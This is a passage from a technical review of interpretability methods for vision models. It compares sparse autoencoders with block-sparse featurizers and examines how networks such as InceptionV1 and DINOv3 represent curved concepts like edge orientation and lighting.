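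Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of activity. They record only whether each atom is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The value hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how strongly atoms i and j are linked once we know the state of all the others, so two atoms that are related only because both depend on a third should have a coupling near zero. Couplings within a manifold are positive under compact capture, where its atoms are active together, and negative under shattering, where one atom switches off as the next switches on. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

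Strong couplings of either sign indicate that atoms belong together, so the method ignores the sign and looks for groups of strongly coupled atoms. It then checks that each group's weights vary mainly along a few axes. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds well. In Llama, the method found temperature, colours and political bias without labels, along with a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text that the researchers hadn't looked for.

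The comparison with other methods covered only three concepts, each with three atoms that the researchers had chosen with the help of labels. The Ising couplings grouped these atoms correctly, but the similarity of their directions did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, worked about as well, so it isn't clear that the Ising model is necessary.

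Fel and colleagues found only a weak correlation in DINOv2 between how similar two atoms are and how much they activate together on the same tokens. This may be partly because, when atoms shatter a curve, neighbours point in similar directions but are rarely active on the same token.

Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround because, under dilution, the same atom may help describe several concepts, which blurs the groups. Goodfire says it is developing SAE designs to find manifolds directly. Block-sparse methods, which switch whole groups of directions on and off together, are one attempt at this.

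### Do curved concepts use up the dictionary?

If one curve can occupy dozens of atoms, a larger dictionary might just describe common curves in more detail and never reach rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues analysed this as a problem of allocation. Let pᵢ be how often concept i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains when it has nᵢ atoms. Training an SAE with N atoms then amounts to minimising

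Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

If every concept is a single direction, a concept's first atom removes most of its loss and a second adds nothing, so N atoms cover the N most common concepts. For a curved concept, every extra atom reduces the loss a little more. If the concept is common enough, its thousandth atom may reduce the total loss more than a rare concept's first atom.

To find out when this matters, they assume that frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) down the list of concepts and that the loss for each concept falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that the SAE covers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

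N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common curved concept took up most of a dictionary's 100 million atoms, and the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause trouble. They suggest that α could be 0.5 to 0.7, because atom frequencies in two language-model SAEs fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their formula the slope equals −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. Atom frequencies also may not match concept frequencies, particularly if several atoms share a concept.

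Better evidence that the problem may be mild comes from tests in which the artificial concept also varied in strength, so that the points filled a thick ring instead of a thin circle. The SAEs then stopped benefiting from extra atoms after about two per dimension, or four for a circle, probably because a ReLU atom has a flat boundary and can't select the same range of angles at every strength. Edges in photographs vary in contrast, so their activations may well form a thick ring. However, Michaud and colleagues ran this test only on ReLU SAEs and a variant with a similar boundary. A TopK SAE, which selects atoms mostly by direction, might keep dividing the ring among more atoms.

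They also looked for signs of tiling in InceptionV1, the only vision model they examined. If 24 atoms evenly tile a circle, neighbours have a dot product of 0.97. In an SAE with 7,680 atoms, trained on the layer with 480 numbers per position, a considerable share of atoms had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Tiling would produce this and would fit with the curve detectors found in the network. But the ReLU design does little to discourage exact duplicates, and similar directions alone can't distinguish duplicates from tiles.

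### How well do SAEs work on vision models?

SAEs may still find useful things despite their flaws, and several groups have tested this on vision models. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs trained without labels would rediscover known categories. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the patch tokens of a DINOv3 model. For each of the 150 categories in ADE20K, they chose the one atom that best predicted which patches showed it, then tested that atom on new images.

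The comparison covers an ordinary SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that its first few atoms alone give a rough reconstruction, and two older methods. Average precision measures how well an atom ranks patches that show a category above patches that don't, and a perfect score is 1. "Categories found" is the share of categories whose best atom has an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Variance not reproduced | Active atoms per patch | Mean average precision | Categories found |
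|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 62% | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Principal components | 35% | 256 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Ordinary SAE | 46% | 64 | 0.31 | 42% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 70% | 6.5 | 0.32 | 45% |

The SAEs matched human categories far better than the older methods, although principal components reproduced the activations more accurately. The Matryoshka SAE did best on categories despite losing 70% of the variance, so reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the atoms are. However, more than half the categories had no atom that passed a fairly low threshold. The test also relies on finding one atom per category, which suits categories like toilets and people but couldn't detect a concept like the direction of the light.

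*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE atoms with a model's own units by scoring each on the ImageNet classes that activate it. The score is the number of those classes divided by the number of classes in the smallest dictionary category that contains them all, so an atom active for every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1. Across all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, 593 SAE atoms scored above 0.75, compared with 6 random directions and none of the model's own units. That is clearly better than chance, but only about 0.1% of the 491,520 atoms scored that high.

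The same researchers trained linear classifiers on the SAE's weights and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches. The results were mixed, although the researchers call them striking. Across three models and four sets of unfamiliar images, the SAE improved accuracy in 5 of 12 cases. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of deliberately difficult photographs but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artwork.

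### Can people understand the atoms?

The most direct test of interpretability so far comes from September 2026. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from language models that scores an atom by how well a description predicts its activity:

1. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model described every square in words.
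2. A language model read the captions from five images that strongly activated an atom, together with the atom's activity in each square, and guessed what the atom stood for.
3. The language model then used this guess to predict the atom's activity in ten other images, half of them strongly activating and half random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity.

The tests covered three SAE designs, three vision models including DINOv2, and three image collections, in 27 combinations. The SAEs reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Scores were also very low on a second interpretability measure, which assesses whether the images that activate an atom resemble each other. The two measures were not strongly correlated with each other or with any standard measure, such as reconstruction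 quality.

Some of the low scores may be due to the captioning model, because captions lose information. They describe textures, shapes and colours, and would probably leave out the edge angles that matter to an atom that responds only to a narrow range of them. The check against human judgement was small. Sixteen people took the test for two atoms, and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score to about zero, so the scores aren't just chance.

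A bigger concern is that two of the three SAE designs were not very sparse. In the standard design about half of all atoms were active on a typical patch, and in the TopK design about a fifth. Stevens and colleagues' ordinary SAE used 0.4%. An SAE that uses half its dictionary for every patch hardly tests the idea that activations are sparse sums of concepts. The third design, which picks atoms one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, used 0.8% of them. Its scores averaged 0.35, against 0.26 for the standard design and 0.08 for TopK. TopK scored lower than the standard design despite being sparser, so sparsity isn't the only factor, but the sparsest design gives the fairest indication of what SAEs can do. Sparsity was also nearly constant within each design, so its correlations with other measures mostly reflect differences between the three designs.

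### What single atoms are good for

A reasonable defence of SAEs is that researchers can test their atoms. An atom is one direction with one weight, so a researcher can look at the patches where it is active, label it, and then change the weight to test the label. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends treating atoms this way, as hypotheses about a model's behaviour. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) agrees that the intervention matters, because finding that an atom is active on similar-looking images doesn't prove that it affects what the model does. A curved surface is harder to test, since the researcher first has to find the surface and decide how to move along it.

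SAEs also don't require anyone to specify a concept in advance. Stevens and colleagues applied their SAE to photographs of fish and found atoms for heads, eyes and dorsal fins, though neither DINOv3 nor the SAE had received labels for body parts. For a task such as finding every patch that shows a fin, it makes little difference whether the atom represents a complete concept or one section of a curve.

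An SAE can also preserve a curve without showing it directly. If eight atoms are arranged around a circle and two neighbours are active at a time, the ratio of their weights gives the exact angle. Bhalla and colleagues point out that, more generally, the weights must still contain the geometry of the activations if the reconstruction is accurate.

The list of atoms doesn't show which ones belong to the same curve. Someone who treats "edges near 30 degrees" and "edges near 40 degrees" as unrelated will count two concepts where the network has one, even if both labels are accurate. Switching off the first atom may have little effect because its neighbours still carry most of the same information, so it would be easy to conclude wrongly that the network doesn't use the angle.

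## Can a method recover a curved concept whole?

A featurizer could keep edges near 30 and 40 degrees together by learning groups of directions from the start, rather than single atoms that must be regrouped afterwards. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel et al., June 2026) presents three featurizers that do this, called block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). The directions in a group, or block, switch on and off together and span a small flat subspace. If a concept's curve lies in that subspace, a single block can represent all of it.

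### The assumed model

Fel and colleagues assume that a network has many low-dimensional manifolds, one for each factor, such as the angle of an edge or the direction of the light. An activation x is a sum of points from a few of them,

x = Σ mᵢ over i in S, with each mᵢ on manifold i,

where S is the small set of factors present in the patch. Bhalla and colleagues built their artificial data in this way. The model also resembles the Minkowski hypothesis, with curved manifolds in place of flat-sided tiles.

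To decompose such a sum, a featurizer has to identify which factors are present and where each lies on its manifold. We can reasonably expect only a few factors in any one patch. But any edge in the patch has an angle, and there is no reason to prefer angles that need fewer coordinates.

Fel and colleagues then add a stronger assumption, that each manifold fits inside a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, b. If the rows of D_g are b perpendicular directions that span the subspace of factor g, its contribution is

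m_g = z_g D_g,

where z_g is a list of b coordinates. So b must be at least the manifold's linear dimension, which is two for the flat circle but can be much larger for other curves. The researchers expect small subspaces in trained networks because large ones would overlap and interfere with one another.

### Why the penalty counts blocks

Suppose that each factor is present with probability p, and that a factor that is present is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V in its subspace. Add random noise with variance σ². The most probable coordinates for a given activation are then the ones that minimise

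½‖x − zD‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln((1 − p)V / p).

The squared error comes from the noise, and the penalty comes from the factors. A block that is off contributes ln(1 − p) to the log-probability, and a block that is on contributes ln p − ln V, wherever in the ball its point lies. Switching a block on therefore changes the penalty by a fixed amount, and moving the point within the ball doesn't change it further. A penalty on single directions applies to each axis separately, and Fel and colleagues regard the shattering of curves by SAEs as a predictable result.

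The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than its size, because V depends on the unit of length. Measuring in inches instead of centimetres would change the formula's optimal number of blocks. This matters little in practice, since two of the three BSFs fix the number of active blocks.

We still need a rule for deciding which blocks are active. If we rotate a block's directions within their subspace and rotate z_g to match, the contribution m_g stays the same. The rule should therefore give the same answer for every choice of axes, so it can depend only on the length ‖z_g‖, which rotation doesn't change. The sum of the coordinates doesn't work because, as with the four-atom circle, it is larger for an edge at 45 degrees than for an equally strong edge at 0 degrees.

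The same reasoning rules out the ReLU, which many SAEs apply to every weight. A block with two non-negative coordinates could reach only a quarter of its plane, and a block with three could reach only an eighth of its space. BSFs therefore allow negative coordinates.

### Three versions

Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so each BSF approximates it. All three rebuild the activation as zD and are trained to reduce the squared error, but they compute z differently. In the formulas below, Π_k keeps the k longest blocks and sets the others to zero.

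- The vanilla BSF uses z = Π_k(xW + w₀). It learns the encoder weights W and the shift w₀ separately from the decoder D.
- The Grassmannian BSF uses z = Π_k(γxDᵀ). The encoder reuses the decoder's directions, which must stay perpendicular to one another within each block, and γ is a single learned number that corrects the scale.
- The group lasso BSF uses z = sh(xW + w₀), where sh shortens each block by a learned threshold θ_g, so that sh(z_g) = max(1 − θ_g/‖z_g‖, 0) · z_g. Its loss also includes a penalty on the total length of the blocks, λ Σ‖z_g‖.

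For example, suppose three blocks have coordinates (3, −4), (0, 2) and (1, 1), with lengths of 5, 2 and 1.4. With k = 1, Π_k leaves (3, −4) as it is and sets the other two to zero. With a threshold of 1.5, sh turns the three blocks into (2.1, −2.8), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). Neither operation changes the direction of a block it keeps, so both preserve the angle of the edge.

If every block has only one direction, the vanilla BSF is a TopK SAE with signed weights. Fel and colleagues use this SAE as their baseline. It has an advantage over the SAEs in the DINOv2 study, because one signed atom can represent both white shirts and black ones.

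### A test with known answers

The researchers first tested the BSFs on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They placed 128 factors at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. All had the same average size. Each data point was the sum of points from four factors, without noise. For each factor, they found the block whose activity best matched the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's variance that block reproduced by itself. For the SAE, they allowed as many atoms as the factor had linear dimensions.

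They also tested two recent methods from language-model research, SMixAE and MFA, and an oracle that knew which factors were active and which subspaces they occupied.

| Method | Variance recovered | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE's average is hard to interpret because half the factors are straight lines. An SAE that recovered every line perfectly and no part of any curve would score 0.50.

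SMixAE also uses small groups of coordinates, but it passes activations through a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values, and it chooses the active groups across a whole batch of data points. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and chose the k longest groups for each data point separately. Together, these changes raised the score to 0.85, but it isn't clear how much each one helped.

MFA (mixture of factor analysers) has a more basic problem with these data. It assumes that each activation comes from one region of the space and varies along a few directions within it. When several regions could have produced an activation, MFA averages their contributions with weights that sum to one. Suppose that one factor contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1). The activation is their sum, (1, 1), but an equal average is only (0.5, 0.5). The repair keeps the subspaces that MFA has learned,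 picks the few that best fit an activation, and solves for contributions that add up to it. Fel and colleagues call this a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption about how activations arise.

The test shows that BSFs work when their assumptions hold, on a kind of data where Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs can fail. But the data suit the method. The factors combine by addition, none has more than three linear dimensions, and the vanilla BSF did best with four active blocks, the true number of active factors. Data in which each point came from a single region would have suited MFA. The artificial space is also less crowded than DINOv3's. Its factors have about 240 linear dimensions in total, or about two per dimension of the space, whereas a DINOv3 dictionary of 8,192 blocks with four directions each has about 43 per dimension.

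### Do other researchers get the same result?

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), from Columbia University, repeated the test with very similar data and the Grassmannian version of the BSF. The BSF recovered 0.77 of the variance on average, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. It still did clearly better, but 0.77 is well below the original figures. Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings, which may explain some of the difference.

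They also regrouped the SAE's atoms after training, using activation statistics. The better of two regrouping methods raised the SAE's score to 0.65, which removed most of the blocks' advantage. When some factors tended to occur together, as they surely do in photographs, regrouping reached only 0.59, while the BSF stayed at 0.77. This is probably the best argument for learning the groups during training. Regrouping relies on atoms of the same concept being active either together or at different times, so it makes mistakes when atoms of different concepts show the same patterns.

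Ten BSFs trained from different random starting points learned broadly similar blocks, which is encouraging because ordinary SAEs can be unstable. Lines, spheres, helices and doughnut surfaces nearly always fitted into one block. Other shapes were sometimes split across two, but every shape fitted into one block in at least one run, so the splits came from training and not from blocks being too small.

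Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent the splits, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made them worse, with every factor splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that had divided a factor between them. Early in training, both blocks moved towards the factor's strongest axes. Then they moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular, each covering variation that the other missed. By then, merging them would no longer reduce the error. The researchers say they don't fully understand why this happens, particularly as the two blocks don't often fire together.

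Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a factor then can't both be accepted at once, so each learns to reconstruct the whole factor. Once they overlap enough, the block that has been accepted more often represents the factor permanently. The share of well-recovered factors rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

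The opposite error also occurred when every block had three directions, with some blocks absorbing up to three unrelated line segments. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to fix this by mixing blocks of different sizes, but none of the four selection rules they tested worked. Larger blocks tend to be longer, so they are selected over smaller ones and absorb the lines. Dividing each length by √b gives the smallest blocks too much of an advantage instead.

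### How many bits does an activation take?

Fel and colleagues compared featurizers on DINOv3, whose factors aren't known in advance, by estimating how many bits it would take to transmit an activation with a given error. This applies the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that compresses the data most. Reconstruction accuracy alone isn't enough for the comparison, because it improves whenever we add blocks, enlarge them or let more of them be active.

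To choose the error level, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to linear probes trained on the exact values. Classification and segmentation performance hardly fell until the error reached about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation was more sensitive, and keeping 95% of its accuracy required an error of no more than about 10%. These figures are a rough guide at best for featurizers, because rounding adds a little error everywhere, while a featurizer with the same total error might leave out a rare concept completely.

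For a featurizer with G blocks, k of them active, the number of bits is

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N.

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G, so the first term is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. The code consists of the active blocks' coordinates, and the residual is the part of the activation that they don't explain. A coordinate with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the permitted error, so it takes 2 bits if the variance is 15 times the error. The residual takes the same number of bits for each of its axes. The last term divides the bits needed to store the dictionary among the N tokens that use it.

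Blocks make the first term much smaller. Specifying which 8 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 89 bits. If each block has four directions, this activates 32 of 32,768 directions. An SAE needs about 362 bits to specify 32 of 32,768 atoms individually.

At 20% error, the Grassmannian BSF described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than the SAE for every number of blocks and active blocks that Fel and colleagues tried. Its best block size was between 2 and 4. For the vanilla BSF, it was between 1 and 3, so in some settings plain directions did as well or better. The group lasso version tolerated larger blocks. The minima are shallow, and the researchers trust only the general direction of the result.

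This comparison, though, keeps the number of active blocks fixed as the blocks grow, so it sets 8 blocks of four directions against 8 atoms, not 32. Specifying which blocks or atoms are active then takes the same number of bits, so the saving from 362 to 89 bits doesn't apply. The BSF does better because its extra directions leave a smaller residual.

A fairer comparison would be between 8 blocks of four and 32 atoms. The SAE could combine its atoms more freely and would probably leave less unexplained, but it would have to save 273 bits elsewhere to match the blocks. If the residual has equal variance along all 768 axes, that is equivalent to reducing the unexplained variance from 25% to about 7%, so the blocks would probably win this comparison too. However, the formula treats all sets of 32 atoms as equally likely. Atoms that share a curve are active in regular patterns, and a better code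 could use these patterns to describe the SAE's active atoms in fewer bits.

Other comparisons have the same problem of matching budgets. Fel and colleagues found that the best single block detected an ImageNet class better than the best single atom did, but they used the class labels to fit a direction within each block, whereas an atom has only one direction. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares BSFs with SAEs on MolmoAct2, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The aim was to make the robot reach for a different object by editing as few features as possible. For edits to image tokens, this took about 20 blocks or 36 atoms. But each block had three coordinates, so the BSF changed about 61 numbers, and it reproduced less of the intended effect (85% against 97%). Blocks did slightly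 better at two other places in the model.

### How many dimensions does a concept use?

Fel and colleagues measured how many of its dimensions each block uses by computing the stable rank of its coordinates on the tokens where it was active. The average levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 directions. In their post for Goodfire, they base the figure on 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 and add that a block with 16 directions rarely exceeds a stable rank of 4. They suggest that this isn't surprising, since photographs are projections of a three-dimensional world.

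Fel and colleagues also computed the effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy that Schulte and Rügamer used for eigenvalues. In the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, blocks of 16 had an average effective rank of about ten. This can be consistent with a stable rank of two to four. For example, if a block has one strong axis and fifteen others with 14% as much variance each, its stable rank is 3.1 and its effective rank is 11.7. The low stable rank therefore reflects how dominant the strongest axis is, and many of the weaker axes may still be in use.

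Both measures count linear dimensions, so a helix can have a stable rank of up to three, and so can a block that combines three unrelated lines, as some blocks did in the Columbia experiments. Running a BSF on a Gaussian control, like the one Ansuini and colleagues used, would show how much of the result comes from the method. It's fair to conclude that most blocks vary along more than one axis, but this doesn't establish that most concepts are two- to four-dimensional. The figure also differs between models. In MolmoAct2, blocks of 16 had a mean stable rank of about 5.3.

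### How to read a block

A block's length ‖z_g‖ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and a researcher can display it as a heat map over the image, just like the weight of an SAE atom. The block's direction and length together also give the position within the concept, which an atom doesn't provide because it has only a weight.

The raw coordinates aren't suitable for showing that position, because the axes of a block are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues therefore collect the contributions z_g D_g from all the tokens where the block is active and find their principal components. If the rows of V_g are these components, the new coordinates are

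u_g = z_g D_g V_gᵀ.

Showing the first three components as red, green and blue, as in the DINOv2 maps, gives each patch a colour that depends on its position within the concept. For a block that responds to arches, the colour changes gradually from the foot of the arch to its top.

The colours show all the variation in a block with three directions, but they can miss most of it in a larger block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) shows one vanilla block with 12 directions whose first three components hold only 35% of its variance.

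Length is also an imperfect measure of presence. If a concept forms a circle of radius 1 whose centre is 2 units from the origin, the length varies between 1 and 3 as the angle changes, although the concept is equally present throughout. If a concept passes through the origin, with white shirts on one side and black shirts on the other, a grey shirt may give a length near zero, and the block will be inactive as if there were no shirt.

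### A plane is not a circle

The block for a rotating edge is a plane that contains the circle, and it can reconstruct the centre of the circle as easily as any point on it. The training objective does not distinguish a circle from a filled disc or from two unrelated lines that cross. The derivation of the penalty has the same limitation, since it assumes that a factor's points fill a ball evenly. In this respect, BSFs fit a model of overlapping flat subspaces, which may contain manifolds or other structures.

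Finding the curve is therefore a separate step. A researcher can measure the intrinsic dimension of a block's contributions, look for a hole in the middle, or fit a curve or grid to the points. Fel and colleagues fitted a curve or grid before moving along a concept to change the images that Stable Diffusion XL produces. Finding the curve is much easier in three dimensions than in 768, and a BSF may be useful for that reason alone. But someone who edits a block without first finding the curve can still move off it, as a straight-line edit did with the simulated car.

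The block size also limits which curves fit in one block. A BSF with three directions per block would have to split a loop that needs ten axes across blocks. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to be a poor match for language and video, where the order of events matters.

### Do blocks capture whole concepts in DINOv3?

Splitting also occurs outside artificial data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature. They describe these experiments only briefly, so it's hard to judge how large the problem is.

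Chang and Krutsylo studied DINOv3 using photographs with outlines of 75 kinds of object, such as birds and doughnuts. For each object, they subtracted the average activation of the surrounding patches from the average activation on the object. They then used training images to choose one block for each category, and measured how much of this difference that block could reconstruct. A vanilla BSF with 4,096 blocks of 12 directions reproduced 80% of the overall variance, but its chosen blocks captured only about 21% of the difference.

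An object category isn't necessarily one concept, so a perfect score shouldn't be expected. DINOv3 may represent a bird through feathers, a beak and a position in the image, each with its own block. The low score doesn't seem to come from having too few directions per block, because going from 5 to 12 in a smaller dictionary with 1,024 blocks left the score at about 22%.

Chang and Krutsylo then used the object outlines during training to encourage the BSF to represent each category with one block. The score doubled to 43%, while the share of variance reproduced fell only from 80% to 77%. In a separate test with 75 blocks, a language model judged whether pairs of patches that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning, such as a type of object or material. It found a shared meaning in 93% of cases with guidance and 60% without it. The gap matters more than the exact percentages,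 because the judge was itself an AI system and having so few blocks probably forced the unguided BSF to combine unrelated concepts.

The small loss in reconstruction is perhaps the more important result, because it shows that two sets of blocks can reproduce DINOv3's activations almost equally well and still divide them up quite differently. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a block corresponds to a unit the network uses.

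## Which visual properties have been found as curves or surfaces?

Two sets of blocks can reproduce the same activations but divide them up differently, so the best evidence for a curve comes from properties that researchers can control. They can draw a line at any angle, or move the sun around a rendered object, and check whether the activations change to match. The evidence is much weaker for other properties, such as the parts of a hand, because nobody knows in advance what shape to expect.

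### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

The best-understood case is the orientation of a curved line. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. As one neuron's response fades, another's rises, so together they cover the full circle of orientations, apart from a few gaps. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on their responses.

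These neurons are among the best-understood features of any network. To check that one of them detects curves, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The strongest responses came from pictures he had labelled as curves. The researchers also drew artificial curves, varying only the orientation and the radius, and some of these raised the neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out from the network's weights how the network detects curves, then built artificial neurons by hand that respond in much the same way.

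Barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes changed a neuron's response by several standard deviations, so the path that the activations follow as a curve rotates may be rough at small scales.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found atoms for several curve orientations that no single neuron detects. The network represents these orientations through combinations of neurons. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two atoms that each respond to one orientation and a third that responds to both. A stronger sparsity penalty weakened the third atom and strengthened the other two, which suggests that the third was an error of the SAE. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples, not a systematic count.

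The neurons and the atoms both divide the circle of orientations into sections. Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian BSF on InceptionV1 and found one block, with 16 directions, that is active at every orientation. When they rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. The loop is expected because the drawing repeats after a full turn, so it is less informative than the finding that a single block covers the whole circle.

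### What the harmonics encode

Fel and colleagues wanted to know how the loop is bent, so they split it into Fourier harmonics. If θ is the orientation and m(θ) the block's contribution, then

m(θ) = average + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …,

where a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors. As the curve makes one full turn, harmonic ω goes round its own plane ω times. Its share of the variance is proportional to ‖a_ω‖² + ‖b_ω‖². The researchers also measured these shares in the network's raw response to the same drawings.

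| Harmonic | Repeats every | Share in the block | Share in the raw response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.2% | 7.4% |

The first harmonic has a different value for every orientation, so it can distinguish an arch from a bowl. The second has the same value for both, because they differ by half a turn, but it distinguishes them from curves that open to the left or right. The third has the same value for curves whose orientations differ by 120 degrees.

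The higher harmonics are ambiguous by themselves but make the representation more precise, much as a minute hand doesn't give the hour but shows the time more exactly. If a curve turns by 10 degrees, the third harmonic moves 30 degrees around its circle. If each harmonic traces a circle in its own perpendicular plane, the shares in the table imply that the loop is more than twice as long as a flat circle with the same variance, so slightly different orientations are more than twice as far apart and easier for later layers to distinguish.

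Harmonics also help to explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond to two orientations 180 degrees apart. Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons read the second harmonic. *Curve Detectors* describes neurons in the layers before 3b that respond strongly to one orientation and faintly to the opposite one. A mixture of the first and second harmonics would produce this pattern. For example, 0.5 cos θ + cos 2θ is 1.5 at 0 degrees, −1 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. This explanation requires the second harmonic to be present in those earlier layers too.

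A Fourier decomposition can describe any closed loop, including a noisy one, so Fel and colleagues tested whether noise could account for the higher harmonics. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced everything else with random noise of the same total variance. The block is active at every orientation, so its output is a linear function of its input and it can't create new harmonics by switching on and off. With the noisy input, the second and third harmonics each had about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the real input. The higher harmonics are clearly not noise, although we might expect any smooth, narrowly tuned set of neurons to produce them.

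### One factor, several dimensions

Only the orientation changes in this experiment, so the loop has an intrinsic dimension of one. Its linear dimension depends on how we count. Suppose that each harmonic's variance is split evenly between two axes and that all these axes are perpendicular. The strongest axis then has half of 58.9%, or 29.5%, and the stable rank is

100 / 29.5 ≈ 3.4.

A single angle locates every point on the loop, yet the loop's participation ratio is about 5.0, and it takes seven axes to reach 90% of the variance. An appendix to the study defines the stable rank with squared eigenvalues, Σλᵢ² / λ₁², which would give about 2.3.

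The claim that concepts in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional on average is based on mean stable rank, which can be higher than the number of factors of variation. The curve block, for example, would have a stable rank of about three with only one property changing. To count the factors, researchers would have to measure the intrinsic dimension of each block's contributions.

Fel and colleagues used blocks with only three directions for most of their experiments on DINOv3, so a loop like this one wouldn't fit in a single block.

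### Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

The best-controlled case in DINOv3 is lighting. Fel and colleagues rendered a series of twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, under an artificial sun. They varied the sun's azimuth (compass direction) and its elevation, from 15 degrees above the horizon to directly overhead. They then ranked the BSF's blocks by how closely each one's contribution varied with the lighting across the whole series.

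Two blocks stood out, one that followed luminance (the amount of sunlight reaching the object) and one that followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active on every 3D model, so they don't depend on a particular shape. As the sun's azimuth changed, the length of the luminance block followed the renderer's true luminance at every elevation. Within the block, the position of a patch's contribution also varied with how brightly that patch was lit.

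This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence of a curve. Luminance is a single quantity, so a straight line can represent it, and an SAE atom whose weight rose with luminance would pass the same test. The sun's position has two coordinates, so a more demanding test would be whether the block's contributions form a surface from which azimuth and elevation can be read. Light from the left and light from the right may produce the same luminance, in which case the block's contributions would have the same length and could be told apart only by their direction.

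The luminance block might also respond to how bright a patch looks, whether that brightness comes from the lighting or the object's shade. A white teapot in dim light and a grey one in strong light can have the same pixel values, so rendering the objects in several shades would separate the two explanations. The best match among thousands of blocks will also look somewhat better than it really is. Consistency across twelve different models makes pure chance unlikely, but testing the two chosen blocks on new models would avoid this selection bias.

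### Camera position and viewpoint

A camera's pose consists of six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. The set of all poses forms a space called SE(3). In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the activations of vision models reflect the structure of this space. They used videos of rooms where only the camera moves, so every change in the activations comes from a change in its pose.

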